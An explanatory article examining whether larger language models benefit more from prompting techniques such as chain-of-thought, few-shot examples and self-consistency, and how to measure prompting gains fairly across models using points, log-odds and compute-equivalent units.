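# Does Prompting Help Larger Language Models More, and Do Single-Prompt Evaluations Underestimate Them?

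## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Researchers test a language model by counting how many questions it answers correctly, and that count depends partly on how they word the request. In a made-up but typical example, a researcher gives one model the same 200 arithmetic problems twice. When each problem comes with the line "Reply with a number only", the model gets 124 right (62%). When the line is "Work through the problem step by step, then give the answer", it gets 158 right (79%). Only the wording changed, so it accounts for the extra 17 percentage points.

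Real gaps can be wider. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested an OpenAI model on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. The model got 17.7% of them right with a plain prompt and 78.7% with the sentence "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer.

Results like this one contribute to a broader claim that larger models gain more from good prompting, that their results vary less, and that a test with one fixed prompt therefore understates what models can do, especially the strongest ones. If that is right, many published scores are too low, and the error grows as models improve. Testing the claim requires carefully defined terms, because studies often use the same word for different measurements.

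### Models, benchmarks and prompts

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each continuation of a text is. It writes by picking a likely continuation, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. The estimates depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including instructions, examples and format.

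A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. GSM8K, a common benchmark, consists of grade-school maths problems with numerical answers. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. A program usually marks each reply by searching it for the answer, so a model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong for writing the answer in an unexpected form.

Most benchmarks also fix a default prompt, a single wording given to every model. Two well-known collections of benchmarks, BIG-bench and HELM, use one instruction template per task, according to *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024). HELM's creators wanted to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations", according to *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025).

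*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, is the source of the terms for prompts with and without examples. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no solved examples. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints the GPT-3 paper's illustration, "Translate English to French: cheese =>". A few-shot prompt adds several solved examples, such as "sea otter => loutre de mer", before "cheese =>". Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as GPT-3 could take in at once. The examples do not change the model's parameters, and their effect ends with the prompt.

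Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this by including worked examples in the prompt. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the question is how many he has now. An ordinary few-shot example would answer only "The answer is 11." Theirs first works out that two cans make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Kojima and colleagues used a single instruction and no examples, but had to prompt the model twice, first for the reasoning and then to extract the final answer from it.

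Self-consistency goes a step further. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had the model answer each question many times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and took the most common final answer. If three chains of thought end in 18, 26 and 18, the method returns 18. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes the rule as

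â = argmax over a of Σₖ 1[aₖ = a],

where aₖ is the final answer of the k-th sample and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The idea is that there are many ways to go wrong and they seldom agree. Strictly speaking the prompt does not change at all here. Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question, so a gain from self-consistency is partly a gain from spending more computation.

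Prompt optimisation uses a program to search for better wording. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such procedure. The program runs a base prompt on practice questions and collects the ones the model got wrong. It then shows a language model the current prompt and those failures and asks for revised versions. It scores the revisions on a second set of questions, keeps the best, and repeats the process, for at most three rounds. Only the final prompt is run on the test questions. This separation matters because if someone tried fifty prompts on the test itself and published the best score, that score would partly reflect luck. Some optimisers also choose the worked examples in the prompt. One of these, used by Aali and colleagues, produced this opening for a medical task: "You are a highly skilled medical expert working in a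 busy emergency room."

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. The program around it, called a scaffold, supplies role prompts and tools and sets the sequence of steps. A scaffold for a coding agent might insert "Run the tests, read any error message and revise your code" after every attempt. Scaffolds, tools and prompts are all forms of elicitation, meaning work after training to get a model to show what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. The institute's list of techniques includes internet access and teams of models that criticise one another, so this range doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

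### Scores and capabilities

A score depends on the test and the prompt as well as the model, whereas a capability is supposed to be a property of the model itself. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI tests, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe how the result was elicited is really "a claim about a testing configuration".

Kojima and colleagues also tested the model on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, using two phrases to draw out the final answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 12.7% with one phrase and 54.3% with the other. Blind guessing would get about half, so the 12.7% can hardly measure what the model knew. More likely, many replies were not in a form that the marking program could read.

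The capability behind a score is harder to define, and writers use the word in at least two ways. Aali and colleagues refer to a model's ceiling, the best score it can reach through changes to the prompt alone. In practice, this is the best score among the prompts they tried. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across related conditions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures the first idea as the share of questions a model gets right in at least one paraphrase, and the second as the share it gets right in all of them.

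Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each worded five ways. It gets 90 right in at least one wording, 60 in all five, and 75 in the original. The 75% score underestimates how many questions the model can get right in at least one wording and overestimates how many it gets right in all five. Lucky guesses also inflate the "at least one" measure. A program that guessed at random among four options, separately for each wording, would be right at least once on about 76% of questions.

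### The prompting gain

The prompting gain of a model m is its score under a better prompt minus its score under the default prompt, on the same test:

G(m) = S(m, better prompt) − S(m, default prompt)

For the invented model at the start, G = 79 − 62 = 17 percentage points. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) already used "prompt gain" for improvement over a basic prompt. The gain can be negative, because a prompt designed to be better may be worse for a particular model. Percentage points are the natural unit for one model, but they are less clearly suited to comparing a model at 40% with one at 95%, which can gain at most five points.

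Both terms of the formula can be defined in more than one way. The default prompt, for example, can be zero-shot or few-shot. On MultiArith, Kojima and colleagues' model scored 17.7% with a zero-shot prompt, 33.8% with eight ordinary examples, and 93.0% with eight chain-of-thought examples. The gain from chain-of-thought examples is therefore 75.3 points if the default is zero-shot and 59.2 points if it is few-shot. Both conventions are in use: the HELM default that Aali and colleagues started from is zero-shot, while Wei and colleagues' "standard prompting" includes examples.

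Smaller details can matter even more. On StrategyQA, the gain from "Let's think step by step" is 42.1 points with the first answer-extraction phrase and minus 2.0 with the second. The instruction mostly made up for a bad default, but someone who read only the first figure would think it helped greatly on these questions.

The better prompt can be the same text for every model, such as "Let's think step by step", or a different text for each, such as one found by running an optimiser separately on each model. With separate optimisation, the gain depends on how well the search went as well as on how the model responds to the prompt.

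### What "larger" can mean

Scale, in the strict sense, is the number of parameters or the amount of training computation. The cleanest comparisons are between models in the same family that differ in little besides scale. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) includes Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

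Companies often don't disclose parameter counts, so many studies compare product tiers instead, such as GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gringras and Salahshoor treat such models as siblings if they came out within 90 days of each other. The higher tier costs more and is usually stronger, but its advantage on a given test can be slight. On the reasoning test in *Strategy-Induct*, an experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 86.72% and the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.45%.

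Other studies compare model generations. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), for example, compares three generations of OpenAI models. A newer model may have more or fewer parameters than its predecessor, and it has usually been trained on different data and in different ways, possibly including training to reason without being asked. Size is therefore only one possible reason why prompting might help one generation more than another.

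A single chart can mix these comparisons. Wei and colleagues' GPT-3 series consists of text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-002, which they presumed to have 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Kojima and colleagues, who used the same four models, note that the 002 model had different fine-tuning data from the 001 models. The step from text-curie-001 to text-davinci-002 therefore changes both size and training, and a jump in the gain at that step could come from either.

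### Three claims in one

With these terms, the broad claim comes apart into three:

1. The prompting gain G grows with scale.
2. Results vary less as scale grows, or as prompting improves.
3. A score from a single default prompt underestimates capability, and does so more for stronger models.

Each part of the claim has its advocates. Brown and colleagues wrote that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores "often grows with model capacity". *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) links high-scoring prompts with low output variance. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what large models can do, and *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about a small share of benchmark problems. But the evidence conflicts, and support for one part doesn't necessarily extend to the others.

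Two invented pairs of models show that the first and third parts of the claim need not be true together. In the first pair, switching from the default prompt to a different one lowers the small model's score from 30% to 25% and leaves the large model's at 60%. The gain grows with scale, from −5 points to 0, but the default prompt underestimates neither model. In the second pair, the switch raises the small model's score from 40% to 55% and the large model's from 70% to 75%. The default prompt underestimates both models, but it underestimates the weaker one more, so only half of the third part is true.

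That half also depends on what capability means. If it means the ceiling, a score from one prompt cannot exceed it, except by luck in the choice of questions, so "underestimates" is true almost by definition. The open questions are then how large the shortfall is and whether it grows with the strength of the model. If capability means dependable performance, a score from one prompt can be too high or too low.

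The second part leaves unclear what the results are supposed to vary across. They could vary across rewordings of the same request, which is called prompt sensitivity, or across repeated runs of one prompt. Aali and colleagues instead report a standard deviation across seven benchmarks. By that measure, a model that scores 90% on an easy test and 40% on a hard one is highly variable, even if rewording the prompts changes neither score.

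When variation is measured across prompts, the second part of the claim can also conflict with the first. A prompting gain is a difference in performance between two prompts, so if the set includes both the default and the better prompt, a model that gains more will show a wider spread. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) suggests this explanation for an exception to its general pattern, in which a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters was less stable than the 7-billion version. Some of the prompts asked for an explanation, and the larger model probably gained more from those than from the prompts that did not.

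## How to compare prompting gains across models of different strength

Prompting gains are harder to compare when the models start from different scores, as a large and a small model usually do. Suppose a better prompt raises a small model's score from 20% to 30% and a large model's from 80% to 88%. The small model gains more percentage points (10 versus 8), but the large model eliminates a larger share of its errors (40% versus 12.5%).

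| Unit | Small model, 20% to 30% | Large model, 80% to 88% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 30 − 20 = 10 | 88 − 80 = 8 |
| Relative increase | 10 / 20 = 50% | 8 / 80 = 10% |
| Share of errors removed | 10 / 80 = 12.5% | 8 / 20 = 40% |
| Change in log-odds | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The small model gains more in points and in relative terms. The large model gains more by the other two measures, the last of which is the change in log-odds. The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so a score of 80% means odds of 80/20 = 4 and a score of 88% means odds of 88/12 = 7.33. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50% and have no upper or lower limit. The large model's log-odds rise by ln 7.33 − ln 4 = 0.61.

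In statistics, an interaction occurs when the effect of one variable, here the prompt, depends on another, here the model. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) renew a warning that the psychologist Geoff Loftus gave in 1978 that a change of scale can make many interactions disappear. In their example of a 100-kilometre drive, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so whether the two gains are equal depends on whether they are measured in speed or time.

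The exceptions are cases where a prompt helps one model and hurts another, or where a model starts behind another and finishes ahead. In these cases, no unit that keeps scores in the same order can make the two models' changes equal. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started below two other models, Luna and Muse, and overtook both after prompt optimisation. Unless this was due to chance, it gained more than they did in any such unit.

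For results that don't cross, the choice of unit depends on the decision being made. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulate a mentoring scheme that cuts resignations from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. A company that wants to keep as many people as possible should mentor the on-site workers, because that prevents more resignations. On the log-odds scale, which might represent job dissatisfaction, the scheme has a larger effect on the remote workers.

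The right measure for language models also depends on the task. For someone with 1,000 separate questions to answer, it is percentage points, since the invented prompt yields 100 more right answers from the small model and 80 more from the large one. Odds are more useful when the model has to carry out a chain of steps that ends at the first mistake. If the chance of success is the same at each step, the average number of steps the model completes equals its odds of success on a single step. The prompt raises that average from 4 to 7.3 for the large model and from 0.25 to 0.43 for the small one.

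### Floors and ceilings

Scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and the practical limits are often tighter. On questions with four options, guessing gets about 25% right, so a model that scores 26% may know almost nothing. A few errors in the answer key can keep every model below 100%. A prompt may improve a weak model's reasoning without producing more right answers, while a strong model has few errors left to correct. Rohrer and Arslan show with simulated data that a ceiling on the scale can by itself make two groups that respond identically look different.

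A calculation shows how much this could matter. It is an illustration and not a finding about real prompts. Suppose a prompt adds exactly 1.0 to the log-odds of every model, weak or strong. That multiplies the odds by k = e ≈ 2.72, and a model that scored p now scores

p′ = kp / (1 − p + kp).

If a prompt raises each model's log-odds of answering correctly by 1, a model at 5% accuracy rises to 12.5% (a gain of 7.5 points), one at 50% rises to 73.1% (23.1 points), and one at 95% rises to 98.1% (3.1 points). The largest possible gain from this shift is 24.5 points, for a model that starts at about 38%.

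Suppose two researchers use this prompt. One tests models that score between 5% and 38% by default and finds that stronger models gain more, while the other tests models that score between 38% and 95% and finds that stronger models gain less. Both measurements are correct, and the prompt shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount. So when an early study of weak models disagrees with a later study of strong ones, the starting scores are the first thing to check.

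Relative increases and error reductions can also mislead. In the same illustration, the relative increase falls steadily as models improve, from 150% to 46% to 3%, while the share of errors removed rises from 8% to 46% to 62%. Reporting only relative increases therefore tends to make prompting look more helpful for small models, and reporting only error reductions tends to make it look more helpful for large ones. Log-odds have no such built-in bias, but using them assumes that equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in whatever the researcher cares about. For prompting gains, it is sensible to follow the advice of a statistics paper on drug combinations, *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing*, which recommends log-odds as the default for results between 0 and 1, and a second scale alongside when the right one is uncertain.

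Some evidence suggests that help in the prompt and model scale do combine in roughly this way. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, put part of a worked solution into the prompt and varied how much of it the model could see. They then fitted accuracy with a single S-shaped curve for each family of models and type of hint:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

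C is the logarithm of training compute or parameter count, and H is the share of the solution revealed. F is a floor, A is a ceiling, L is the lower end of the curve, and the function σ turns log-odds into a probability. Scale and hints add together inside the brackets, so a given hint substitutes for the same multiple of scale in a small model as in a large one. For the two most widely tested kinds of hint, the curve's predictions differed from the measured accuracies by an average of 3.1 and 3.3 points.

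But hints are a special kind of help because they give away part of the solution, and the weakest models could hardly use them. In Delphi, a series of models trained on one recipe with different amounts of compute, the models trained with fewer than 10²² operations got at most 12% of GSM8K problems right even with the whole worked solution in the prompt. A constant shift in log-odds is a useful baseline, but only for models that can use the help.

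### Compute-equivalent gain

Another approach is to express a prompt's benefit as the extra training compute needed to match it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the better prompt, and we estimate that a model from the same family would need compute C′ to reach that score with the default prompt. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the better prompt improved the score as much as multiplying the training compute by five would have.

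Davidson and colleagues used published results, without running experiments, to estimate how much extra training compute would match the gain from prompting. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with solved examples beat the 175-billion-parameter version without any. All sizes of GPT-3 were trained on the same amount of text, so compute was proportional to size, and the gain was equivalent to multiplying compute by at least 175/6.7, or about 26. On two other benchmarks, the factor was only about 2. They estimated a factor of about 9 for chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K, because the technique improved Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than increasing its size to 540 billion did.

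This unit is closely related to log-odds. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 1.0 to a model's log-odds on some test, then a prompt that adds 1.0 is equivalent to ten times the compute, whether the model starts at 5% or at 95%. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the same idea to a change in training instead of a prompt. It fits an S-shaped curve of this kind to the compute and scores of OpenAI models, then uses the curve to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed roughly nine times as much compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on a test of difficult science questions.

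The measure's weakness is that it depends on how much scaling helps as well as how much the prompt helps. If larger models score barely higher on a test, even a small gain from prompting looks equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this inflated their figure for chain-of-thought prompting. The largest PaLM had trained on too little text for its size, so scaling up to it appeared to help little. When they repeated the estimate with newer models, they got values between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, the 175-billion-parameter model did worse than the 52-billion one, so the formula gave a meaningless 0.05, even though chain-of-thought prompting had raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

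Their procedure also favours high values, because they generally kept the highest estimate when they could calculate one from several pairs of models for the same benchmark. They also warn that researchers may choose benchmarks that make a new technique look good.

Comparing models of different sizes is also difficult because the compute-equivalent gain may change with model size. Davidson and colleagues therefore decline to extrapolate their figures to larger models. They also point out that the measure could equally be defined as the compute that the better prompt saves, and that the two definitions then give different values. Research on training methods has a similar problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the estimated rate of progress depends strongly on the algorithm chosen as the reference point.

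The comparison is hardest for the strongest models, which are the ones the broad claim is most concerned with. No larger model exists to compare them with, so C′ has to be extrapolated beyond the available data. Epoch AI notes that the implied training run may be impossible, because there might not be enough text for it. Eli and Joel, who studied the measure for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, judged the existing data insufficient for forecasting. For dangerous capabilities, they recommend testing directly on the relevant benchmarks.

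### What a fair test needs

Measuring gains in a better unit does not fix a comparison that treats the models differently. A study that tests whether larger models gain more from prompting should meet five conditions.

1. The models come from one family and differ only in scale. This is harder than it sounds. Of the five families that van Adrichem and colleagues used, only Delphi was explicitly built as a series on one data recipe.
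2. Every model gets the same default prompt, and the same program marks the answers. Kojima and colleagues' StrategyQA results show how much even the phrase that draws out the answer can matter.
3. Every model gets equal prompting effort. Giving all of them the same optimiser may not be enough, since the chess study found that the best optimiser varied from one model to another. Some searches found nothing better and returned the original prompt, and a researcher who had tried only those would have recorded a gain of zero. A fairer rule is to give each model the same set of optimisers and the same budget of attempts.
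4. The final scores come from held-out questions, which played no part in choosing the prompt, because some models may owe more of their practice score to luck than others. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024), models optimised their own prompts, and the results carried over to new questions more reliably for Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters than for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral.
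5. The analysis tests the interaction between prompt and model directly.

Studies often skip the last condition. They test each model separately, find a significant gain for one and not for the other, and conclude that the first gained more. But the two gains may be nearly the same size and fall on either side of the threshold for significance. A direct test puts all the answers into one equation, for example

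log-odds of a right answer = a + b·(better prompt) + c·(large model) + d·(better prompt × large model),

where each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. The small model's gain is b and the large model's gain is b + d, so the question is whether d differs from zero. In the invented case at the start, b is 0.54 and d is 0.07.

*PILAPS* (2026), a bilingual benchmark of how models infer what a speaker means, tests whether the effect of rewording a prompt depends on the model's origin, and detects no such dependence (p = 0.36). The same method would work just as well with scale in place of origin.

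Rohrer and Arslan warn that it takes surprisingly large samples to detect an effect that is merely weaker in one group than in another. In the invented case, the two gains differ by 2 points. With 200 questions and four scores that vary independently, the standard error of that difference is about 5.6 points, too large to distinguish the difference from noise. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take roughly 6,400 questions. Using the same questions for every model and prompt usually reduces the number needed, but a benchmark of a few hundred questions is still unlikely to show whether a small difference is real.

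### Relative gains in the PRIME study

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, report that smaller models "benefit disproportionately" from better prompting. They tested seven open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on a chess puzzle in which the model must place the last queen so that no queen attacks another. The default prompt described the board and asked for the final placement. The better prompt also stated the rules, required a step-by-step check, specified the answer format and included worked examples. They gave each model 200 boards with each prompt.

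The paper's headline comparison is between relative gains of 244.9% for the smallest model and 66.8% for the largest. The comparison looks different in the other units. In this table, the errors removed and the changes in log-odds are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Default to better prompt | Relative gain | Points | Errors removed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% to 83.8% | 244.9% | 59.5 | 78.6% | 2.78 |
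| Qwen3-14B | 28.2% to 85.8% | 204.3% | 57.6 | 80.2% | 2.73 |
| Gemma3-12B | 30.5% to 88.2% | 189.2% | 57.7 | 83.0% | 2.84 |
| Gemma3-27B | 37.2% to 89.5% | 140.6% | 52.3 | 83.3% | 2.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 45.2% to 94.3% | 108.6% | 49.1 | 89.6% | 3.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.8% to 92.1% | 137.4% | 53.3 | 87.1% | 2.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.8% to 96.4% | 66.8% | 38.6 | 91.5% | 2.97 |

The smallest model's gain is almost four times the largest model's in relative terms and about one and a half times in points. Measured in log-odds, the largest model gains slightly more. Much of the fourfold difference comes from dividing by the smallest model's low starting score. Xu and colleagues observe that gains in points vary much less than relative gains, and they mention ceiling effects.

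The seven models also come from several families, one of them specialised for code. In all three pairs of models from the same line, the larger model has the smaller gain in points. The change in log-odds falls slightly from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-14B and from Gemma3-12B to Gemma3-27B, but rises slightly from GPT-OSS-20B to GPT-OSS-120B.

*PRIME* also expresses the benefit as an increase in model size, much as the compute-equivalent gain expresses a benefit as extra training compute. It estimates that the better prompt made Gemma3-12B equivalent to a model 8.5 times larger, or about 102 billion parameters. But Gemma3-12B scored 88.2% with the better prompt, and no model in the study came near that with the default prompt. Even the 120-billion-parameter model scored only 57.8%, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond the data.

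Xu and colleagues tested each model's gain separately and found all seven significant, but they did not test whether the gains differ. A rough calculation from their scores, again treating them as independent, shows that the smallest model gained 20.9 points more than the largest, with a standard error of about 5.5. In log-odds, the largest model gained 0.19 more than the smallest, with a standard error of about 0.5. The smallest model very probably gained more points than the largest on this puzzle, but we can't tell from these scores whether it responded more strongly to the prompt or just had more room to improve.

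## Evidence that larger models gain more from examples and step-by-step reasoning

The claim that larger models gain more from prompting goes back to GPT-3. Brown and colleagues tested different sizes of the model on 42 benchmarks, both without solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with them (few-shot). The average zero-shot score rose steadily with size, but the average few-shot score rose faster. They concluded that larger models are better at in-context learning, which means picking up a task from the prompt alone.

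GPT-3 itself sometimes gained only modestly from examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with as many as would fit in its input. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage of text, it scored 81.5, 84.0, and 85.0 out of 100 under the same three conditions.

Examples demonstrate the task and also show what form the answer should take. An experiment on a later GPT-3 model suggests that the form matters a good deal. Kojima and colleagues put worked examples from a commonsense quiz in front of algebra questions. Both tests are multiple-choice, and the quiz examples raised the algebra score from 22.4% to 31.9%, more than half of the improvement from algebra examples, which raised it to 39.0%. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, the same quiz examples raised the score from 17.7% to only 27.0%, while arithmetic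 examples raised it to 88.2%. So some of the widening gap in GPT-3 may come from larger versions being better at copying an answer format.

### Chain-of-thought examples

The effect of size is larger for chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues tested two families of Google models, LaMDA and PaLM, at several sizes. They compared two prompts that contained solved examples, only one of which showed the reasoning. These are the results on GSM8K, with the changes in log-odds calculated from the published scores.

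| Model | Standard examples | Chain-of-thought examples | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 420M | 2.6% | 0.4% | −2.2 | −1.89 |
| LaMDA 2B | 3.6% | 1.9% | −1.7 | −0.66 |
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 | −0.71 |
| LaMDA 68B | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 | +0.39 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 | +0.88 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 | −0.19 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 | +1.39 |
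| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 | +1.80 |

In both families, the small models do worse with chain of thought and the large ones do better. That difference in direction would remain whatever unit we used to measure accuracy. The gain also keeps growing at the top of each family, in both points and log-odds. The small models' losses are slight, though. PaLM 8B's drop of 0.8 points is about ten questions out of 1,300, which could easily be chance.

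Wei and colleagues wrote that chain of thought brings gains only in models of around 100 billion parameters, but in their own results it tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion. Their claim that it hurts most models under 10 billion parameters fits the data better, although PaLM 8B gained slightly on four of their five maths benchmarks.

Some tasks seemed not to benefit from scale until the prompt included step-by-step reasoning. In one, the model has to join the last letters of two words, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". With standard examples, the three sizes of PaLM scored 2.6%, 6.8% and 7.6%, from smallest to largest. With chain-of-thought examples, they scored roughly 18%, 85% and 99%. Tests using only the standard prompt would have suggested that making the model nearly 70 times larger had almost no effect.

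The small models produced fluent but illogical chains of thought. They made simple arithmetic mistakes and failed to apply a procedure to new symbols, even when the examples spelled out every step. They also often repeated themselves or never gave a final answer that the grading program could read, so formatting failures account for part of their poor performance.

Wei and colleagues also read 45 wrong answers by PaLM 62B. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding the question, 18 to a missing step, and 7 to other causes. PaLM 540B avoided a substantial share of the errors in each group. One question asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted 4 feet to 48 inches and divided by 6 to get 8.

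### Step-by-step reasoning without examples

Kojima and colleagues found much the same pattern when they replaced worked examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step." They tested 17 models with 0.3 to 540 billion parameters. When the models answered directly, scores on MultiArith and GSM8K barely rose with size. The added sentence did not help the smaller models, but with it, scores rose steeply with size in three families: the original GPT-3, the GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions, and PaLM. For the largest PaLM, the sentence raised MultiArith from 25.5% to 66.1% and GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%.

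The original GPT-3 and PaLM show a similar rise without text-davinci-002's newer fine-tuning data, so that data is less likely to be the only reason text-davinci-002 gained so much.

The wording could still be improved. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes a program that collected chains of thought ending in correct answers, then searched for an opening sentence that made them more likely. It found a longer sentence that proposes working the problem out "in a step by step way" to make sure the answer is right. With this sentence, the model that Kojima and colleagues had used scored 82.0% on MultiArith, up from 78.7%, and 43.0% on GSM8K, up from 40.7%. These gains are small compared with the effect of asking for reasoning at all.

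### Why reasoning in steps favours reliable models

Arithmetic can explain why asking for step-by-step reasoning would hurt one model and help another. Suppose a problem takes five steps, every step has to be right, and mistakes at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of such problems, while one that does so 95% of the time solves 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%. If both would score 20% by answering at once, writing out the steps lowers the weaker model's score by 3 points and raises the stronger model's by 57.

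The curve is also steeper near the top. Raising accuracy on each step from 70% to 75% adds about 7 points to the final score, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds about 18. Steady progress on individual steps can therefore look as if a new ability has suddenly appeared.

Wei and colleagues passed the equations in each chain of thought through a calculator program to correct arithmetic errors without changing the rest of the reasoning. On MAWPS, a collection of mostly short maths problems, Google's 20-billion-parameter UL2 scored 16.6% with standard examples, 19.1% with chain of thought, and 42.7% with chain of thought and the calculator. PaLM 540B scored 79.2%, 93.3% and 93.5%. PaLM gained far more than UL2 from chain of thought alone (14.1 points versus 2.5), but UL2 gained more when the calculator was added (26.1 points versus 14.3). UL2 had evidently set up many problems correctly and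 then got the sums wrong. Arithmetic wasn't its only weakness, however, because the calculator raised its score on the longer problems of GSM8K only from 4.4% to 6.9%.

An analysis of 50 wrong answers from LaMDA 137B supports the same conclusion. In 46%, the chain of thought was almost right, with one minor mistake such as a calculation error or a missing step. The other 54% contained major errors in understanding or coherence that better arithmetic would not have fixed.

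The benefit of chain of thought seems to come from steps that the model writes before answering and then builds on, as the five-step calculation assumes, and not just from the extra computation. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of extra computation by having LaMDA 137B write a row of dots in place of the reasoning. It scored 6.4% on GSM8K, about the same as with standard examples (6.5%) and well below its 14.3% with chain of thought. Writing the reasoning after the answer didn't help either (6.1%).

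The assumption of independence is less likely to hold, because a model can correct an early mistake or change a right answer to a wrong one. Kojima and colleagues saw their model do the latter when it kept reasoning after reaching the right answer.

### Voting over several answers

Self-consistency, in which the model answers many times and the most common answer wins, also favours models that are already fairly reliable. For a yes-or-no question, if each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of five is right with probability

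p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

This raises 60% to 68% and 80% to 94%, but lowers 40% to 32%, because voting makes the model's most common answer even more common. The gain is largest, at about 15 points, when p is around 76%, and shrinks as p approaches 100%.

The formula applies to a single question, not to a benchmark score. A model that always gets the same 60% of questions right and always gets the others wrong gains nothing from voting. On numerical questions, unlike yes-or-no ones, the right answer can also win without a majority. If a model gives the right number 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over seven other numbers, the right number will usually win a vote among 40 answers.

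Wang and colleagues reported that the gains from self-consistency grow with scale. The table shows how much self-consistency added to ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on three tests. Gains are in points, with the gains in log-odds, calculated from their scores, in brackets. The easy part of ARC consists of science questions.

| Test | UL2 20B | LaMDA 137B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +3.2 (0.61) | +10.6 (0.62) | +17.9 (0.81) |
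| MultiArith | +4.3 (0.39) | +23.9 (1.06) | +4.6 (2.07) |
| ARC, easy part | +8.2 (0.37) | +4.0 (0.23) | +1.1 (0.28) |

On GSM8K, the largest model gained more than five times as many points as the smallest, but only about a third more in log-odds. On MultiArith, PaLM started at 94.7%, so it could gain at most 5.3 points. Its log-odds rose the most, but that figure depends on a few remaining errors. On the science questions, UL2 gained the most by either measure. The three models come from different families, so any of these trends could reflect differences in training.

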